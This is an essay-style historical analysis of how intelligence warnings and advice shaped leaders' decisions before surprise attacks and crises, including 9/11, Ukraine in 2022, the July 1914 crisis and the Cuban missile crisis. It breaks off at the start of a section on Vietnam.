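If the documents are accurate, Netanyahu received a strategic warning and kept his policy. But the warning was about a war on several fronts, not an invasion from Gaza, and a more aggressive strategy might have started a war instead of preventing one.

On 25 November 2026, Israel's newly elected parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a state commission of inquiry into the October 7 attack. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that the bill needs three more readings and would require an interim report within a year of the commission being set up. Such a commission may still find more fault with officers than with ministers. In 1974 the Agranat Commission called for the removal of three generals but declined to judge Meir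 or her defence minister, ruling that a minister could reasonably rely on the army's advice. Al Majalla points out that commanders leave signed orders, whereas cabinet discussions rarely establish who was to blame. Official histories can therefore overstate the part intelligence failures played in a surprise attack and understate the part played by policy failures.

### September 2001

On 6 August 2001, President George W. Bush received an intelligence brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It noted suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, as well as recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. It gave no date, target or names. Bush later told the 9/11 Commission that he had found it historical in nature. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed an al-Qaeda attack inside the United States again before 11 September.

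Lower-level officials had more specific clues. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Osama bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. In August the FBI's Minneapolis office arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The CIA had known since early 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but it put him on a watchlist only in late August 2001. He was one of the hijackers. No one assembled these clues for the president, and even together they did not reveal the plan.

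An essay in Small Wars Journal classes Pearl Harbor and the September 2001 attacks as tactical surprises, since the government knew who the enemy was. It counts the Iranian revolution of 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as strategic surprises, because they left officials no time to build new programmes or alliances. In 2001, tactical warning failed at the first two steps, and later reforms of American intelligence focused largely on those steps. Strategic warning reached Bush but seems to have failed at the fourth step, since it changed little about security at home. Most of the reports in the summer of 2001 pointed to targets abroad, and American embassies and forces there took precautions, so Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) goes too far in claiming that nobody in the government responded.

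### Dahl's explanation

Dahl argues that success takes both precise tactical warning and receptive leaders. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. By then the codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's naval messages, which pointed to an attack on a place code-named AF. To check that AF was Midway, an American island base, they had the garrison there radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. Some analysts in Washington still expected a different target, but Admiral Chester Nimitz, the new fleet commander, trusted the codebreakers and sent his carriers to wait near Midway, where American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

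Dahl also examines the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed 224 people. The ambassador in Nairobi had repeatedly asked for a safer building. Months before the attack, an informant had also described a plot to bomb the embassy with a truck, but the warning failed because officials doubted him.

Leaders may wait for tactical warning even when they fully believe a strategic warning. Suppose a leader accepts a 50 per cent chance of an attack within the year. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance in any one week is about 1.3 per cent. On the invented figures used earlier for Israel's call-up in 1973, mobilizing was worthwhile only when the chance of war was above 2 per cent. The leader would have no good reason to mobilize in any given week, even though an attack within the year is as likely as not. A tactical warning that raised the chance for one week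 to 20 per cent would justify mobilizing. Cheaper measures, such as stronger cockpit doors or a larger garrison, do not depend on knowing when an attack will come.

Receptiveness is the weaker half of Dahl's theory. Anyone can call a leader receptive after he has acted on a warning, so the theory needs evidence from before the event, such as what he asked for or whether he had moved forces on earlier reports. Nimitz also faced a different situation from his predecessor at Pearl Harbor. The country was already at war, the earlier disaster had shown what Japanese carriers could do, and sending ships to meet a possible attack carried little political risk.

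### Ukraine, 2022

The United States and Britain declassified intelligence on Russia's invasion plans and publicized suspected Russian plots, including one to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity as a pretext for war. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

The French and German governments doubted the American and British forecast of an invasion, and their reasoning was partly right. General Thierry Burkhard, who commanded the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The invasion did prove enormously costly, but Putin based his decision on his own mistaken expectation of a quick victory. American analysts reasoned similarly in 1973 when they inferred from Arab weakness that there would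 be no attack.

President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly complained in January that foreign talk of imminent war was causing panic. He later told the *Washington Post* that openly warning Ukrainians would have cost the economy about $7 billion a month. He may have disbelieved the warning, or he may have half believed it but judged that acting on it openly would harm Ukraine and so help Russia. Ukraine called up reservists only on 23 February, the day before the invasion.

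American intelligence agencies warned Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022, and his administration disclosed the plans publicly, but this did not deter Putin. He did not need secrecy to invade, and Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight. Many American analysts also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

The warning still did some good. Britain flew about 2,000 anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January. Western governments had time to prepare sanctions, which they imposed within days, and Russia's claims of Ukrainian provocation persuaded few of them. Ukraine's armed forces moved many aircraft and air-defence units shortly before the first strikes, so some Russian missiles hit empty positions. Ukrainian forces held Kyiv, but they had been fighting Russia and its proxies since 2014, and nobody can say how much of their survival they owed to the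 warning. In the south, where they were less prepared, Russian troops crossed from Crimea and took the city of Kherson in about a week.

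## Did overload and stress bring on the war of 1914?

In the last days of July 1914, the great powers of Europe threatened one another openly, and telegrams carried each threat to the other capitals within hours. One explanation of the First World War is that leaders had more of this information than they could use, and too little time and sleep to think about it. A rival explanation is that the leaders who did most to cause the war understood the danger weeks earlier and accepted it.

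The main decisions came within six weeks:

- 28 June: Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo.
- 5 and 6 July: Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened.
- 23 July: Leopold Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, sent Serbia an ultimatum that he expected it to reject.
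- 28 July: Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- 29 and 30 July: Tsar Nicholas II ordered part of the Russian army to mobilize. The next day his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to mobilize all of it.
- 1 to 3 August: Germany declared war on Russia and then on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded Belgium, and the British government, whose foreign secretary was Sir Edward Grey, declared war on Germany.

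### Measuring hostility in the files

In the early 1960s a group at Stanford University led by Robert North tried to measure how the crisis looked to the people in charge. *Violencia y hostilidad*, the Spanish version of a 1964 paper by Holsti, Brody and North, describes the method. The group collected documents that heads of state, heads of government, foreign ministers and their deputies in the five main powers had signed between 27 June and 4 August. Coders picked out more than 5,000 perceptions, recording who held each one, whom it concerned and what action or attitude it described. They rated these from 1 to 9 for hostility and four other qualities, such as friendliness and frustration. Separately, they rated the violence of 354 military actions reported in newspapers and military histories.

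Average hostility in the German and Austro-Hungarian documents rose from 3.5 just after the murder to 6.9 on 1 and 2 August. In the documents of the Entente (Britain, France and Russia), it rose from 3.7 to 6.1. Hostility was the only one of the five qualities significantly related to the violence of the powers' actions when the others were held constant.

The paperwork also grew quickly during the crisis. The group divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation. One period covers the 14 days from 3 to 16 July, while each day from 26 to 31 July is its own period. Leaders were therefore producing documents about 14 times as fast in the last days of July as in that earlier period, and the amount they had to read must have grown too.

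Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, used this material to study the effects of stress. He could not measure the statesmen's anxiety directly, so he compared documents from before 29 July with those from the final week, when hostility was high. Two coders' judgements agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.87 out of 1. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, quotes Holsti's later summary of the findings. As stress rose, leaders worried more about time and focused more on immediate consequences than on distant ones. They often disregarded information that did not fit their expectations. They also thought they and their allies had fewer and fewer choices, but believed their adversaries remained free to choose.

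This last belief is easy to find in the documents Holsti cites. Wilhelm told Nicholas that the tsar could still prevent disaster. Grey thought Germany could start mediation by pressing a button, and Wilhelm thought Grey could keep the peace by restraining France and Russia. Leaders who believe this will wait for the other side to stop. Holsti recognized that such statements could be a bargaining tactic, meant to leave the opponent with the last chance to back down. But he pointed to the generals' preparations as evidence that neither monarch was merely bluffing.

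### How overload might narrow attention

Overload and anxiety are different problems, although they often occur together. A minister who receives 14 times his usual number of telegrams must skim them, leave some unread or let a clerk choose which ones he sees, however calm he is. Anxiety may make him misread a telegram even when he has only one to read.

In George's account, a leader who sees a threat to something he values becomes anxious and copes in ways that affect how he uses information. He may put off the decision and stop asking questions. He may also talk himself into one option to escape the strain of choosing, and waste time he could have used to learn more. Under acute stress, people tend to overlook parts of the problem, fall back on familiar solutions and neglect side effects. They may also conclude that only the opponent can prevent a disaster. This matches Holsti's picture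 of 1914, but it is weak confirmation because George drew on the Stanford studies.

Moderate stress can improve performance, and George cites detailed studies of other crises in which leaders decided as well as usual or better. He adds that the researchers could not easily tell moderate stress from acute stress. Without a separate measure of stress, the theory can explain any result, because researchers can infer that stress was moderate after a good decision and acute after a bad one. Schafer and Crichlow's study of 31 later decisions found that stress made very little difference.

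A Russian mistake on 25 July may show narrowed attention, but ordinary carelessness explains it at least as well as overload does, because it came the day before the great increase in documents. While approving a proposal to mobilize four army districts and the Black Sea fleet, Nicholas added the Baltic fleet in his own hand. According to a history that Holsti quotes, none of his ministers pointed out that this would be a hostile act towards Germany. Wilhelm soon cited Russian torpedo boats in the Baltic when he refused Bethmann's plea to leave the German fleet in Norway.

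Sazonov's trouble with mobilization had even less to do with the number of telegrams. He wanted to put pressure on Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, but the Russian generals had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. *The Outbreak of World War I* explains that some senior civilians in this period could not see their own armies' detailed war plans, and often did not realize how much those plans would limit them. Jost calls this kind of gap between agencies a silo. It would have remained even in a quieter week, though an honest briefing in June might have closed it.

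### What the Stanford figures can support

Signed documents are an incomplete record of what leaders perceived. The Stanford group's list of British and German officials left out the generals and Winston Churchill, who ran the navy and called up its reserves on 1 August after the cabinet had refused to agree. Conversations often left no record, and leaders sometimes wrote to impress others or to shift blame. Holsti replied that the most private papers, including Wilhelm's notes in the margins of telegrams, gave much the same results. This is a good answer to the charge of propaganda, but it doesn't address the missing conversations.

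Coding choices also affected the results. Holsti and colleagues reported that Germany and Austria-Hungary overestimated the hostility of their opponents' actions, while the Entente underestimated it. The Entente result comes almost entirely from five of the twelve periods, in which its score for perceived hostility against itself is zero on a scale that starts at one. Presumably the coders found no statements of perceived hostility in those periods, and the zeros count that silence as a lack of fear. The Entente's perceptions average 1.7 points below the violence of the other side's actions with the zeros included, and 0.2 points above it without them.

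A more serious difficulty is that nearly everything increased as war approached. Hostility and violence had a correlation of 0.64, but both rose over the twelve periods. Removing a steady rise from both sets of published figures reduces the correlation to about −0.2, which could easily be chance. These data therefore cannot separate the effect of hostility from that of anything else that grew during the crisis. Hostility may still have had an effect, because the calculation would also remove one that built up steadily. Holsti's comparison of the final week with the weeks before has the same weakness. He also acknowledged that he had not settled how many messages amount to an overload.

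The escalation may not have required overload. *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications* (McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes, 1967) proposed a model in which a leader's sense of hostility depends only on its previous level and on the latest hostile messages. Under this model, leaders could alarm one another even when they were rested and had little work.

### The comparison with 1962

If leaders show the same signs of stress in crises that end peacefully, stress alone cannot explain war. Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, complained that most writers studied one crisis in detail and never had to compare it with another. Holsti planned such a comparison in 1965, and his 1972 book, *Crisis, Escalation, War*, compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that American leaders in 1962 also felt short of time, but they tried to gain more time and to leave their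 opponent a way out.

*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) found that British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 exaggerated the other side's desire for power when they reported its statements, and played down their own side's. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did not show this pattern, which is another difference between the two crises. Stress therefore seems more dangerous when each side also has a distorted picture of the other.

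Two crises can't establish much more than that. Unlike the leaders of 1914, those of 1962 had to fear nuclear weapons, and they had fewer governments to deal with. *New insights on international crises* (1988) notes that scholars had come to see the danger of generalizing from such an unusual case. Latouche (1972), reviewing *Crisis, Escalation and War*, objected that Holsti's focus on individuals left out imperialism and class conflict, which might have shaped both crises. Holsti answered doubts about how typical 1914 was by arguing that even if only one crisis in ten went the same way, that would be alarming in a nuclear age.

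### Leaders who accepted the risk

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had deliberately risked a general war in 1914, and even wanted one, in pursuit of power in Europe. His supporters point to a meeting that Wilhelm held with his military chiefs in December 1912. Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) quotes an admiral's diary, in which the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called for war "the sooner the better". A contributor to the book argues that the same leaders carried out a careful but badly miscalculated plan in 1914. The diary is strong evidence that Moltke wanted war but weaker evidence of a plan, because the admiral was complaining that Moltke had not proposed an ultimatum to bring the war about.

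In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) used the disputed diary of Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler, to reconstruct what he calls a "calculated risk". Bethmann feared Russia's growing strength and closer ties between Britain and France. He backed a local war in which Austria-Hungary would defeat Serbia. On this reading, he knew this might lead to war with Russia and France and hoped to avoid it, but he accepted the risk because the crisis might also split the Entente.

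Lieber (2007) goes further in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*. Drawing on newer research, including work on German army papers that became available after the Cold War, he denies that German leaders expected a quick victory, misunderstood modern war or lost control of events. He concludes that they provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. Herwig, in *Military Doomsday Machine*, also argues that small groups in each capital chose war deliberately and for practical reasons.

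If Lieber is right, Germany's leaders hardly needed a better forecast of how destructive the war would be. But they could have known that it would be long without knowing that it would destroy their monarchy. Bethmann could have understood that he was risking a general war and still misjudged how likely it was, who would join it and how it would end.

### Shared miscalculation

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely. Clark argues that power shifted so often among monarchs, ministers, generals and ambassadors that governments struggled to read one another's intentions. Otte's *July Crisis* also concentrates on individual decisions. Otte attributes the war more to reckless and incompetent statecraft, especially in Vienna and Berlin, than to a design for conquest.

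In an essay discussed in an H-Diplo/ISSF forum (2017), Marc Trachtenberg finds that Russian and French leaders, like Germany's, thought about fighting before their position worsened. Verso Books' *Prudence vs Recklessness* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that the old restraints among the powers had broken down, that two of them acted forcefully despite a grave risk of general war, and that the others then believed they had to respond in kind.

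Misjudgement and deliberate risk may each explain a different part of the crisis. Holsti and colleagues themselves distinguished a local war against Serbia, which Austria-Hungary planned deliberately, from the unplanned escalation that followed. Jervis has pointed out that misperception can make a dangerous policy look safe and later make war look inevitable, so that striking first seems the only way to limit the damage. Leaders in Berlin could have made the first error in early July, and leaders in several capitals the second by the end of the month. By then there may have been little chance of keeping the peace. Jack Levy, who analysed the crisis using rational choice theory, concluded that war was already likely when the archduke died, and that leaders' limited options kept narrowing.

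### What better information would have changed on 5 July

Overload is a poor explanation for Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary. Wilhelm and Bethmann made that promise during the quietest two weeks in the Stanford data, when their side's hostility score was only 3.6.

Germany's leaders lacked some important facts, but not every missing fact would have changed their minds. Suppose they thought that a general war was 70 per cent likely to come later anyway, and that it would then do Germany 100 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting would be 70 units. A war now would do 60 units of harm if Britain stayed out and 80 if it joined. On these invented figures, proof that Russia was willing to fight would not have stopped them, because even a certain war with Russia and France looked better than waiting. Proof that Britain would join would have stopped them. So would good evidence that a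 later war was only 50 per cent likely, but spies could not have got that from a foreign ministry.

A spy could not have learned Britain's decision either, because the cabinet was still uncommitted on 30 July. In the spring of 1914, German intelligence learned that Britain had agreed to naval talks with Russia. Grey denied that any were under way, and Berlin stopped trusting his assurances. The intelligence was accurate, but it made British offers of mediation less believable a few months later.

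Germany's ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, later testified that German leaders had been ready to risk British entry, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. If so, even firm evidence that Britain would fight might not have changed their decision on 5 July. But Bethmann's behaviour at the end of the month suggests that it could have had some effect. On 29 July Grey warned that Britain might have to intervene quickly if Germany and France became involved. Wilhelm was furious, but on 30 July Bethmann urged Vienna to accept mediation, though he may partly have been preparing to blame others for the war. Meanwhile, Moltke was telling the Austrians to stand firm and mobilize against Russia at once.

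## Did good counsel end the Cuban missile crisis?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a leader taking good advice and avoiding a war. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy debated privately with a group of advisers for most of a week, then announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

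Several members of Kennedy's group, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), later wrote admiring accounts of its work. Kennedy had secretly recorded most of the meetings, so historians can compare these memoirs with what people said at the time. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern concludes that the memoirs are unreliable accounts of the meetings.

### Warnings before the crisis

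Khrushchev rejected good advice before the crisis began. According to Morgan, foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told Khrushchev that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in the United States. Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan openly opposed the plan. Other aides and Cuban officials urged Khrushchev at least to announce a defence pact and the shipment of conventional weapons. He kept everything secret and did not ask his intelligence analysts how the Americans would react.

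American analysts misjudged him too. On 19 September they wrote in a Special National Intelligence Estimate that sending such missiles to Cuba would break with all previous Soviet policy. However, the Soviet Union had stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany for about six months in 1959. The CIA had described this in a January 1961 report, which the analysts had not seen. John McCone, the CIA director, did expect missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles there must be protecting something more valuable.

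The estimate was already wrong when it appeared, because the first missiles had reached Cuba on 9 September. But the late discovery was mostly a policy failure. On 10 September, a small group led by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, stopped U-2 flights over the middle of the island. One U-2 had just strayed into Soviet airspace, China had shot down another, and the group did not want to lose another. Four flights along the edge of Cuba detected nothing. Morgan thinks a direct flight might have found the missiles on 15 September, a month before they were discovered. A more alarming estimate might still have shortened the delay.

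Reports from spies and refugees helped to end the pause in direct flights. The CIA received roughly 1,000 of these reports after the missiles arrived, and perhaps a dozen mattered. Intelligence officers used a few of that dozen to argue for a new direct flight, which took the photographs of 14 October.

### From air strike to blockade

The photographs confirmed that there were missiles in Cuba. They also gave Kennedy time to think, because neither Khrushchev nor Fidel Castro knew he had the photographs.

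On 16 October Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards military action. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) recounts that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the missiles did "not at all" change the strategic balance. The group still refused to accept them. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against deploying such missiles, and he now remarked that he should have said "we don't care". *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes him explaining that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. The group therefore found the missiles unacceptable more for reasons of politics and credibility than for military ones.

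McCone had been right about the missiles, but his advice was dangerous. In a memorandum of 17 October, which the State Department has published, he proposed giving Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours to start dismantling the missiles. If they refused, he wanted a "massive surprise strike" on airfields, missile sites and anti-aircraft sites.

Other advisers argued against a sudden attack. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared it to Pearl Harbor. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the Soviet Union could retaliate in Berlin or Turkey, and advised Kennedy to make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Sherwin believes the two men helped change Kennedy's mind, though his evidence is circumstantial and Kennedy strongly disliked Stevenson.

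On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the air force's tactical aircraft, told Kennedy that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. Morgan counts 36 medium-range missiles in the Soviet plan, so between two and four might have survived, each with a one-megaton warhead. By then Kennedy already preferred a blockade, and Sweeney's estimate confirmed his choice.

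The recordings do not show a careful process. Bernstein finds that ExComm barely examined why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. Nobody suggested that he might want to protect the island from an American attack, although the United States had backed the Bay of Pigs landing the year before and was still running sabotage missions in Cuba. On 18 October Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy to try diplomacy first, but ExComm never seriously considered it.

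The sociologist David Gibson, whose study of the recordings Morgan summarizes, finds that nobody could explain how a blockade alone would get the missiles out. The group reached agreement partly by dropping awkward subjects, such as the danger of later having to bomb missiles that had become operational. Members also adjusted their arguments once they knew which way Kennedy was leaning. This debate would score poorly on a checklist of the kind Welch criticized, yet it ended with a less dangerous choice than the one most members had favoured on the first day. If the news had leaked on 16 October and forced an immediate response, Kennedy might well have ordered an air strike.

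### What Llewellyn Thompson advised

Llewellyn Thompson had just returned from five years as ambassador to Moscow, where he got to know Khrushchev well. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called him "our Russian in the Room". *The Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), a biography by his daughters, credits him with helping to move the group from a strike to a blockade. Sherwin says that Thompson and Bohlen at first argued for a strike, which is hard to reconcile with Bohlen's letter of 18 October unless Bohlen changed his mind within two days.

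Thompson believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the missiles to force the Western powers out of Berlin. At their last meeting in Moscow, that summer, Khrushchev had told him at least five times that he would sign a treaty ending Western access to the city. But Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and Morgan reports that almost no historians still support this explanation. Thompson's acquaintance with Khrushchev may have misled him on this point.

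Advice served Kennedy better on Saturday 27 October. Khrushchev had sent a private letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. That morning he publicly added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains a transcript of the day's meetings, in which Kennedy says that Khrushchev cannot retreat from a public demand and that the Jupiters will have to go. Thompson answers, "I don't agree, Mr. President". He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from an invasion, and a promise not to invade would let him say so.

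Thompson also thought a trade would be a bad deal. Khrushchev's wording could cover aircraft and technicians as well as missiles, so an even exchange might leave Soviet forces in Cuba. He suspected that Khrushchev had read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposing the same trade, mistaken it for an official hint, and increased his demands. Historians now think the column did prompt Khrushchev's second letter.

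Kennedy agreed to answer the first letter and leave Turkey out of the reply, but he was not persuaded. He said he was certain that Khrushchev would come back with the demand about Turkey.

Thompson had advised leaving Khrushchev a way out, but he also favored force after ExComm learned that afternoon that a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. He recommended "continued forceful action", such as stopping a Soviet ship or destroying an anti-aircraft site, and recognized that this would kill some Russians. He assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate, but Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on U-2s, and officers in Cuba had disobeyed him. Kennedy put off any reprisal. He seems to have been right both to follow Thompson's advice on the letter and to reject his advice on force.

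### McNamara's story and the secret trade

McNamara did much to make Thompson's advice famous. According to the Harvard Gazette (2004), he told an audience at Harvard that Khrushchev had sent a "soft" message and a "hard" one, and that most advisers wanted to answer the hard one until Thompson bravely told Kennedy this would be wrong. He also told the story in Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*. Two decades later, Air Mail's *"Fog of War" Director Errol Morris on Loving Robert McNamara* (2025) repeated his claim that Thompson had saved the world from nuclear disaster.

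The transcript contradicts this account. The "hard" message was an offer to trade missiles, and Kennedy was the person in the room most willing to accept it. Bundy had proposed answering the first letter as soon as the second arrived, and most of the group agreed with him. Thompson was therefore defending the majority's view against a president who wanted to concede more. McNamara himself dismissed the "soft" letter that evening as "twelve pages of fluff".

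Kennedy argued that most people would consider it fair to trade the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The missiles in Turkey were obsolete, and he did not want to end up invading Cuba because he had refused to give them up. His advisers feared that America's NATO allies would feel betrayed. According to the official summary at the JFK Library, he replied that Europeans did not realize the choice might be between invading Cuba and removing the missiles from Turkey.

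That evening Kennedy kept a few advisers behind, probably including Thompson. He told them that his brother Robert would promise the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey in four or five months, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret. Bundy later credited Rusk with suggesting this formula, so Kennedy did have help. Bernstein says only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of the deal, and that it stayed hidden for about 25 years. In an article for History News Network, Stern argues that the story of Kennedy cleverly ignoring the second letter was invented to conceal the deal.

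Some accounts now exaggerate in the other direction. In WNYC Studios' *Missile Crisis Memories*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that everyone except Kennedy wanted to bomb Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did recommend an air strike by Monday 29 October, followed by an invasion. But most of the civilians wanted to give the first letter a chance, and by Saturday evening Ball and McCone were ready to trade the Jupiters. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why the United States should give them up for nothing when it could exchange them.

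Thompson may have been right that Khrushchev would settle without the trade. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev had already told his colleagues to accept the public terms when Dobrynin's report of the secret promise arrived. By then he was alarmed because his own officers had shot down the U-2 without permission and Castro had sent a message suggesting a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded.

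Kennedy knew none of this, so the secret promise was a sensible precaution. Suppose he thought the letter alone had a 60 per cent chance of success, and that adding the promise would raise it to 80. He would have halved the chance of failure by giving up missiles he considered useless.

### What Washington did not know

American officials had excellent photographs of the missile sites but a poor idea of what else was in Cuba. The table compares what they believed with what Sherwin and Morgan later found.

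| Subject | What officials believed | What historians later learned |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | 10,000 to 12,000 | About 43,000 |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Launchers were present, but nobody assumed they had nuclear warheads | 104 tactical warheads, including six bombs for aircraft |
| Soviet submarines near Cuba | No known nuclear weapons | Four, each with a nuclear torpedo |
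| Loss of the U-2 on 27 October | Moscow had ordered it | Officers in Cuba had disobeyed Moscow |

The tactical warheads should not have been a complete surprise. On 26 October McCone showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna, a short-range rocket, and pointed out that it could carry a nuclear warhead. Nobody followed this up, and the Joint Chiefs did not allow for it when they recommended an invasion. Americans did not learn that the warheads had been in Cuba until 1992, when a Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, told a conference in Havana.

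Invading troops would have faced tactical nuclear weapons. Soviet troops had moved three cruise missiles with 14-kiloton warheads, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, close to the American base at Guantánamo Bay. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, had moved some of them nearer to remote combat units. He later wrote that nothing but these weapons could have stopped a massive assault. Morgan thinks that the Soviets would probably have used tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion and that the United States would probably have responded with its own. He considers escalation to strategic weapons less likely but possible.

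Historians disagree about who could have ordered the use of nuclear weapons. Gribkov said the Soviet commander, Issa Pliyev, had permission to use tactical weapons against a landing. A written order to that effect lacks the defence minister's signature, and during the crisis Moscow reserved the decision for itself. But the cruise missile warheads had no locks, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have launched a missile. Officers who expected an attack did break an order from Moscow when they shot down the U-2, though firing a nuclear weapon would have been a much larger step. Historians also disagree about the submarines. Sherwin says their captains had authority to use the nuclear torpedoes, while Morgan describes the torpedoes only as defensive weapons.

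### Judgement and luck

Kennedy's admirers can point out that he took time before acting, chose a blockade that kept other options open, refused to retaliate for the downing of a U-2 and offered Khrushchev a concession. Sherwin credits him with insisting on an exit that Khrushchev could accept, but argues that "good luck substituted for good information and good judgment". He thinks most of the advice Kennedy received would have led to war.

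Bernstein lists dangerous events that neither leader controlled. The Strategic Air Command announced its highest alert short of war in an uncoded message. A base in California test-fired a long-range missile during the crisis. On 27 October another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to help it. In *Nuclear Folly*, Serhii Plokhy draws on Soviet unit records and stresses how badly both leaders misread each other. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that people become overconfident about controlling nuclear crises when they leave luck out of the explanation.

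Luck and judgement were sometimes hard to separate. Late on 27 October, American ships used small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow what these signals meant, but there is no evidence that the message reached the submarines. When an American aircraft then fired warning shots, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought he was under attack and shouted that he would launch his nuclear torpedo. Sherwin says he came within seconds of firing it, though in Morgan's more recent account he was not quite so close. An officer carrying signalling equipment briefly blocked the ladder, giving Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, time to convince Savitsky that the Americans were only signalling. The blocked ladder and Arkhipov's presence on that submarine were luck, but his advice was good and the captain took it.

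A leader cannot prevent every accident, but he can affect how long the danger lasts. If each day of public confrontation carried a 3 per cent chance of an accident that led to war, the total risk over the six days from 22 to 28 October would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent. Over 20 days it would be about 46 per cent. Extra time had helped Kennedy think during the secret week, but delay became dangerous once both sides' forces were on alert. The secret promise was valuable partly because it made a quick settlement more likely.

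### Whether Kennedy's aversion to war mattered more

The Joint Chiefs had the same photographs as Kennedy and recommended an invasion, so intelligence cannot explain why he held back and they did not. Some of what he did not know, such as the number of Soviet troops and the tactical warheads, would have made an invasion look even worse, but he was already trying to avoid one. He told his press secretary that a mistake could kill 200 million people. This is good evidence that his fear of nuclear war did more than his information to keep the peace. Khrushchev shared that fear, and Sherwin considers Khrushchev's reluctance to fight the most important reason that war did not come.

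But Kennedy favoured an air strike on 16 October despite his fear of war. The arguments over the following days helped him see where a strike might lead, and Thompson later gave him a reason to think Khrushchev could retreat.

It is also unclear how cautious Kennedy would have remained if Khrushchev had refused his terms. Blight, who edited the transcript, believes Kennedy would have made the trade openly or tightened the blockade rather than go to war. Sherwin describes a plan Rusk suggested, in which the head of the United Nations would propose the trade so that Kennedy could accept it. But Morgan thinks Kennedy intended to order air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October. If Morgan is right, Kennedy dreaded nuclear war but was still two or three days from sending troops against nuclear weapons he didn't know were there, because nobody had told him.

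## Why did pessimistic estimates not stop escalation in Vietnam?

Kennedy had less than two weeks to settle the Cuban missile crisis, but he and Lyndon Johnson had years to think about Vietnam. For most of that time, CIA analysts doubted that the United States could win the war. In early 1963 the United States had more than 10,000 military advisers in South Vietnam, helping the government fight the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. Two years later Johnson began steady bombing of the North and sent combat troops to the South. By early 1968 he had about half a million troops there.

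Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* compares the estimates with the decisions. Ford was a senior CIA analyst who drafted some of the papers he discusses, so he knows the episodes well but has a stake in the conclusions. He admits this and records several occasions when the analysts were wrong.

### The estimate of April 1963

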